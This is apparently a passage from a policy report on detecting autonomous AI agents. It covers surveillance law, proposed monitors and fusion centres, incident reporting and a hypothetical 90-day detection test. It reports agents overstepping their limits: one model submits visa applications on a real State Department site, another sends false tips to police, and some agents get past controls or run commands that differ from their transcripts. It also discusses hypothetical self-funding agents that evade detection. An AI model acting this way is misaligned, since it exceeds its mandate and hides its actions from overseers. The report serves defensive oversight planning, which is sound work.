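Foreign intelligence law has a similar gap, and the end of Section 702 would widen it. In June 2026 two senior Republican senators asked the administration to identify targets it might lose and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to replace the missing authority. The government says that more than 60% of the President's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under the section. This is evidence that the section is useful for gathering intelligence on human targets, but it doesn't show that a similar power would find AIs.

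The argument against widening the definition of "target" is that police can already aim warrants at accounts and facilities. Once they suspect a crime, they can use a subpoena or warrant to get everything in Ostrel's case that would reveal the AI's plan, including its prompts, notes and payments. They lack an early reason to look, and a wider definition wouldn't give them one.

Opponents also worry about what agencies would collect while looking for an AI adversary. An agency that targeted Ostrel's account would collect messages from its three workers. If the law let the agency target the underlying AI model instead, it could collect the prompts of every customer who used that model. According to the Democrats' fact sheet, Section 702 captures an American's information only when a foreign target communicates with or about that American. That limit would be much less reassuring if the target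 were a model that millions of people talk to every day.

The record of Section 702 partly supports both sides. FBI searches for Americans' information fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, which suggests that tighter rules can limit a broad power. But Goitein warns that the FBI failed to track all its searches, so the true number may be much higher. EFF (2026) wants the FBI to get a warrant before it looks at Americans' communications, but *Section 702*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the government doesn't need a warrant to read what it already lawfully holds. In February 2025 a federal district court became the first to find that such searches can require a warrant, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that the case was on appeal.

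A similar dispute preceded the 2016 change to remote searches. At a U.S. Courts hearing, the American Civil Liberties Union acknowledged that the government faced a "conundrum" when it didn't know where a computer was, but urged the rule-making committee to reject the amendment. Other critics thought Congress should decide whether to create such a power. Their objection would apply even more strongly to surveillance of AI, because a court that stretched "individual" or "entity" to cover software would change several laws at once without a vote.

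The evidence supports a small change better than a general power to search for AIs. Congress could let a judge approve interception of a named account when there is probable cause to believe it is being used for conduct that would be a listed crime if a person did it. The other existing limits would stay, including the 30-day maximum and the requirement to try ordinary methods first. Police often couldn't tell beforehand whether a person or an AI was using the account, so the standard of proof should be the same for both. Otherwise police would have an incentive to call a human suspect an AI.

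## Building and testing a detection capability

A judge can let the police watch an account only after somebody has found a reason to suspect it. No US agency clearly has the job of finding suspicious accounts, and the companies with the best records rarely compare them. Researchers and former officials have proposed several organisations that could do this work. Other experts think ordinary computer security would deal with most of the danger, leaving a new organisation much less to do.

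### Proposals for joining the records

Bollinger and colleagues propose an international monitor, independent of AI companies and of any single government. It would be federated, with universities, charities, government institutes and individual volunteers each collecting evidence and sharing it under common standards. Most of the evidence would be public, such as shared chatbot conversations, code, domain registrations and company filings that mention chip purchases. Government AI safety institutes would ask companies for the rest, since some institutes already test models before release. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly supplements its nuclear inspections with public information.

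The researchers estimate that the monitor would need about $50 million over its first two or three years. They want philanthropists to provide most of it, with a limit on any one funder's share. They acknowledge that donors may lose interest and that the monitor could not demand records. They also think cloud companies and model providers are unlikely to share much voluntarily. The monitor might have found the German wiki posts sooner, because volunteers later traced them with public data. It would have little chance of finding Ostrel's agent, whose prompts, bills and messages are private.

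The monitor's files would also attract spies, and an AI adversary could use the files to learn what defenders look for. Bollinger and colleagues would therefore publish general methods but share the detailed signs used for detection only among practitioners.

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) makes a second proposal, an AI threat fusion centre that would combine government intelligence about threats with AI companies' knowledge of their models. Hersman, who used to run the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, wrote the article after the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, in a dispute over how easily people could get round the models' safeguards. Access returned at the end of the month. Hersman described the episode as a "pickup game" in which government and industry made up the rules as they went.

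She worries mainly that hostile states and other people will misuse AI, especially to make biological weapons. A centre built to counter such misuse would look for dangerous customers, so it might never examine Ostrel, whose director and workers are harmless. But unlike the federated monitor, it would have secure channels to the companies.

After the September 2001 attacks, American states and cities set up dozens of fusion centres to share information about terrorism. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2012 that the centres' intelligence reports were often late, mostly unrelated to terrorism and sometimes a danger to civil liberties. Collecting records in one place didn't help when analysts had no clear idea of what to look for.

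Two think tanks have proposed roles for existing bodies. CNAS wants a Commerce Department centre to lead on AI risks and exchange more information with AI companies. Somani and colleagues at RAND want governments to prepare emergency protocols before a serious loss of control. The costs in the table are inferred from what each design would need, except for those of the first design.

| Design | Records it would join | Who would run it | Cost | How it could fail |
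|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated monitor | Public records and whatever companies agree to share | An independent international body | About $50 million over two to three years | Companies withhold logs; donors leave; attackers steal its files |
| AI threat fusion centre | Government intelligence and companies' knowledge of their models | The US government with AI companies | Cleared staff and secure premises | The two sides distrust each other; analysts look only for human misuse |
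| CNAS's lead centre | Model tests and information from AI companies | Commerce Department | Expansion of existing work | It needs another agency to obtain warrants |
| RAND's emergency protocols | Evidence from AI laboratories and affected networks | Governments with AI companies | Drills and analysts on call | Work starts after the harm does |
| Incident reporting | Developers' logs and outsiders' reports | Developers, who report to government agencies | Mostly staff time at developers | Developers miss incidents or understate them |

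A government could combine these designs because they cover different records. Volunteers are well placed to search the open web, but only a body that can get companies to preserve their logs would have much chance with Ostrel.

### Incident reporting and its gaps

Incident reporting is the most advanced area. On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate advanced AI agents. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits, even if no outsider is affected. It also covers near-misses, which could have become control incidents but didn't.

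A recent case shows why the agencies wanted a new term. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Nobody had hacked the model, and the department said its systems were not compromised, so a conventional cyberattack report would not have fit the case.

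An agent that follows a hacker's hidden instructions does not count as the primary cause of a control incident. The Hugging Face investigators could not have made that distinction at first, because they didn't know who was behind the intrusion. A reporting desk should therefore accept reports before anyone has classified them.

The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has gone further than the voluntary practices by saying developers must disclose incidents immediately. A senior defence official is designing the disclosure process. Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA, which normally helps victims of cyberattacks, had no visible role in the task force when it began.

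A developer can report only the incidents it notices. In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, which Anthropic detected in late September and reported to the police in early October. First reports can also be incomplete. Kobie (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* that both companies had found their earlier accounts too narrow.

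Hoefer points out another problem, which is that regulators and plaintiffs can use a frank report to learn what a company knew and when. Aviation offers a partial solution. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, and NASA removes identifying details before it shares the lessons. A similar rule for AI could protect companies that promptly report near-misses, but not companies that have harmed somebody.

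Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The Philadelphia case supports this, because the police had to wait for the developer to discover its mistake. The practices do call for developers to coordinate with affected parties and to open channels for outsiders' reports, and the German wiki's moderator could have used such a channel. But a victim of Ostrel's agent would have no developer to call, and might not know that an AI was involved. A public reporting desk would help, as would requiring companies to give victims the relevant logs within a fixed time.

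Many of the responsibilities remain unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a May meeting of more than 400 participants, lists evidence collection, information sharing and the division of duties among developers, deployers and users as future work.

### Attribution in RAND's exercise

RAND's rogue-AI exercise tested what leaders would want from a detection capability. Smith and colleagues ran the two-hour exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. A total of 50 people played, 17 of them current or former officials and 33 analysts.

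In the first half of each run, nobody told the players who was responsible for the attack, and their plans for China depended on the answer. They would have treated a Chinese attack as an act of war and tried to head off a move against Taiwan. After a terrorist attack, they wanted China in an international coalition, and against a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. Wrongly blaming China could therefore have led them to prepare for war with a country whose help they needed.

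Players also wanted to know who had built or owned the AI, whether the attack was deliberate or accidental, and whether more attacks were coming. They doubted that the government could find out alone. Most AI experts work for private companies, and much of the evidence would belong to the owners of the affected networks.

In the second half of the exercise, the organisers said a week had passed and uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The exercise therefore shows how much leaders would value attribution, but not whether investigators could provide it in a week. There is reason to doubt that they could, because two cooperating companies took nine days to connect the Hugging Face break-in with OpenAI's agents, even though the agents had left behind the name of an OpenAI server.

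The players identified some steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. A detection team could recommend these on the first day while it continued to investigate. In future runs, Smith and colleagues may give players a rapid way to attribute attacks, which would show how much having one changes their decisions.

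### The case for ordinary security

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the broadest case against special treatment in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect people to control advanced AI with methods engineers already use for other systems, such as giving a program only the access it needs, auditing what it does, and installing automatic cut-offs. They also argue that defences often work better outside the AI model. A model may lack the context to distinguish a marketing email from a fraudulent one, but an email filter can check the sender and the link.

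The 2026 incidents strongly support this view. Experts quoted in CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) said the companies' test environments lacked both adequate technical controls and outside monitoring. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a package store that they could also write to. If the developers had allowed connections only to a short list of approved sites, their agents could not have posted on the German wiki or applied for visas. The most useful alarms at both OpenAI and Hugging Face came from ordinary security monitoring.

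The security executive Mario Vuksan argues more narrowly in *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (2026) that nearly all the year's agent incidents ran through the software supply chain, the outside code and services that programs depend on, and had little to do with how capable the models were. This fits the Hugging Face break-in but not the wiki posts or visa applications, which went through ordinary web pages. Vuksan co-founded a company that sells supply-chain security.

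Ordinary security also stops human criminals, so the money spent on it is useful even if no AI adversary exists. A locked server keeps out intruders without anyone having to identify them, which avoids most of the false alarms that come from searching millions of accounts. Ordinary security also doesn't require a company to read its customers' prompts, whereas dedicated detection intrudes on those customers to look for an adversary that nobody has yet confirmed exists.

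Supporters of dedicated detection reply that security controls help only where somebody applies them. OpenAI acknowledged in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its agents had got past existing controls. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Many smaller organisations will secure their systems less well than an AI laboratory can.

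Another question is what an agent does with access it is supposed to have. CNAS argues in *Agent Security RFI*, its response to a US government consultation, that an organisation using an agent must trust the agent's judgement as well as its code, because the agent chooses its own actions. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, says existing response methods don't deal adequately with decisions whose reasons nobody can observe. It warns that an organisation that can't tell how far a problem extends may shut down far more than necessary.

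### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to monitor how AI is used and how it fails, and Bollinger and colleagues draw heavily on ordinary cybersecurity. They disagree mainly about whether an AI can survive for long outside any organisation that is responsible for securing it. If it can't, better security at laboratories and likely victims would deal with nearly all the risk. If it can pay its own expenses, as Ostrel's agent does, it might never set off an intruder alarm.

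Supporters of ordinary security and supporters of dedicated detection also disagree about whether looking for signs specific to AI would find anything that ordinary monitoring misses. Neither side has published a test that would change its mind, but their arguments imply some. Supporters of ordinary security should reconsider if investigators found an AI that had run for months on its own resources without exploiting a flaw that standard controls would have closed. Supporters of dedicated detection should reconsider if laboratories adopted the October practices, incidents nearly stopped, and thorough searches elsewhere found nothing.

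That evidence could take years to arrive. Defenders could get some of it sooner by planting harmless test agents and comparing how many each detection approach catches. They would first need records, a way to compare those records, and people who can interpret them. Most of these would also help against human attackers.

### Keeping the right logs

The first priority is to record what agents do and store the record where the agents can't change it. Some agents in the Hugging Face break-in ran different commands from those in their transcripts, so a developer should also record traffic at a network gateway that the agents don't control. Cloud companies and model providers should keep records of account details, network addresses, connection times and payments long enough for a slow investigation. Keeping them for six months would have covered most of the delays in the 2026 cases.

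Prompts are the most private records, because they may contain medical questions, legal advice or a company's plans. If a provider with 10 million customers kept everyone's prompts for six months, a single theft could expose all of them. The provider could instead keep prompts longer only for accounts that fail a first automated test, about 0.1% of accounts in the earlier false-alarm example. It would lose the early prompts of any adversary that the test missed, but accepting that loss is reasonable because it avoids storing everyone else's prompts.

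The provider should require a second employee to approve each request to read saved prompts, and should record who reads them. Once an analyst clears an account, the normal deletion date should apply again.

### Agreeing on what to share

Companies need a named contact at every major provider who can act on a warning at any hour. They also need a way to find out whether they are worried about the same customer. They can use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that compares two companies' lists and shows which entries appear on both without revealing the rest.

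Ostrel's two model providers could use it to compare the company numbers, payment accounts and cloud addresses of customers they had already flagged, without showing each other their full customer lists. If Ostrel appeared on both lists of flagged customers, each provider could preserve Ostrel's prompts and ask the cloud company to do the same.

Even a match reveals private information, because each company learns that its customer also uses a competitor and is under suspicion there. The agreement should therefore limit comparisons to flagged accounts, ban commercial use, and exclude prompts unless the law allows their disclosure. Voluntary sharing seems unlikely, so a government may have to require participation or protect participating companies from lawsuits.

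### Training mixed teams

An analyst who has spent years tracking hackers may not know how an AI agent stores its instructions, and an AI researcher may never have followed a payment through a shell company. Bollinger and colleagues recommend joint exercises and staff exchanges between open-source investigators and AI safety organisations. They also want people who understand the institutions where AI is used. A former purchasing officer, for example, might be the first to notice that a supply system had started to favour odd contracts.

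Short exercises could be enough at first. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment company funded by US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes situation. Teams could also practise analysis of competing hypotheses, which CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. They would list every plausible culprit, check each piece of evidence against all of them, and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. In RAND's scenario, this would discourage a team from settling on China as the culprit too early.

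The teams will need AI to sort the records, but people should check its work. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models under test, because there is so much data. CyberScoop reported that NIST, NSA and CISA caution against relying on AI alone. Critics complain that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on a few small research groups, including METR, and ask why the companies don't use established incident-response firms. A team could include people from both the research groups and the incident-response firms.

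Training gives more people a reason to handle private records. The organisers can mostly avoid this by training analysts on invented companies such as Ostrel, and giving them real records only when they join a case.

### A 90-day test

Suppose two model providers, a cloud company and a cryptocurrency exchange agree to a 90-day test. Together they have a million business accounts. Testers set up 40 harmless agents, each with its own company. Twenty are noisy and try to break into decoy computers that the testers own. The other 20 are quiet, like Ostrel's agent. They rent computers, pay their bills and hire people who have agreed to take part.

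Two teams look for the agents separately. The ordinary team uses the companies' normal security alerts, while the dedicated team also has the extra logs, the matches between companies and a list of AI indicators. Neither team knows which accounts belong to the test. The results in the table are invented.

| Result | Ordinary team | Dedicated team |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy agents caught within 90 days | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
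| Quiet agents caught within 90 days | 2 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Quiet agents caught within 30 days | 1 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Harmless accounts flagged | 400 | 2,000 |

The dedicated team adds almost nothing against the noisy agents, as Narayanan and Kapoor might expect, but it does much better against the quiet ones. Suppose both teams faced the same quiet agents. Both caught one, the dedicated team alone caught eight others, and the ordinary team alone caught one other. If the teams were equally good, each of those nine disagreements would be like a coin toss, and the chance that at least eight would favour the dedicated team would be 10/512, about 2%.

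The detection rate is much less certain. Nine out of 20 is 45%, but with so few agents, the true rate for agents of this kind could plausibly be between 23% and 68%. Testers would need about four times as many agents to halve that range.

An average detection delay is misleading if it leaves out the agents that were not caught. Even if the dedicated team took an average of 24 days to catch its nine quiet agents, 11 others were still running on day 90, so the median delay for all 20 is more than 90 days. The share caught within 30 days is more useful, because many providers delete prompts at about that point. The dedicated team caught 30% in that time.

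Checking the team's 2,000 false alarms at two hours each would occupy about eight people for the whole test, compared with fewer than two for the ordinary team. The 27 planted agents it caught were about one in 75 of its alarms, but that share depends on how many agents the testers planted. If only four real adversaries of the quiet kind were among the million accounts, the team could expect to find about two of them, with roughly 1,000 false alarms for each one found.

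The agents themselves would be fairly cheap. At $75 a day each, model use for 40 agents would cost $270,000 over 90 days. Computers and wages would be extra. The agents would need spending limits, an automatic shutdown, and access only to services that had agreed to take part. A referee outside both teams should hold the list of planted accounts and step in if an analyst is about to call the police about one.

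Real customers would lose the most privacy, since the dedicated team would investigate 2,000 harmless businesses. The companies could require analysts to start with bills and network records, and let them open the prompts of no more than 200 accounts during the test. To measure false alarms, the companies need only the number of harmless accounts and the reason for each alarm. They should delete the names so that the test doesn't leave behind a list of innocent businesses that were treated as suspects.

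Before the test, the companies should also agree on what result would end the extra collection. For example, they might delete the additional logs and return to normal retention periods if, in two consecutive tests, the dedicated team didn't catch at least three more of the quiet agents than the ordinary team. Different people should design the agents each time, so that the dedicated team can't pass the second test by remembering the first.
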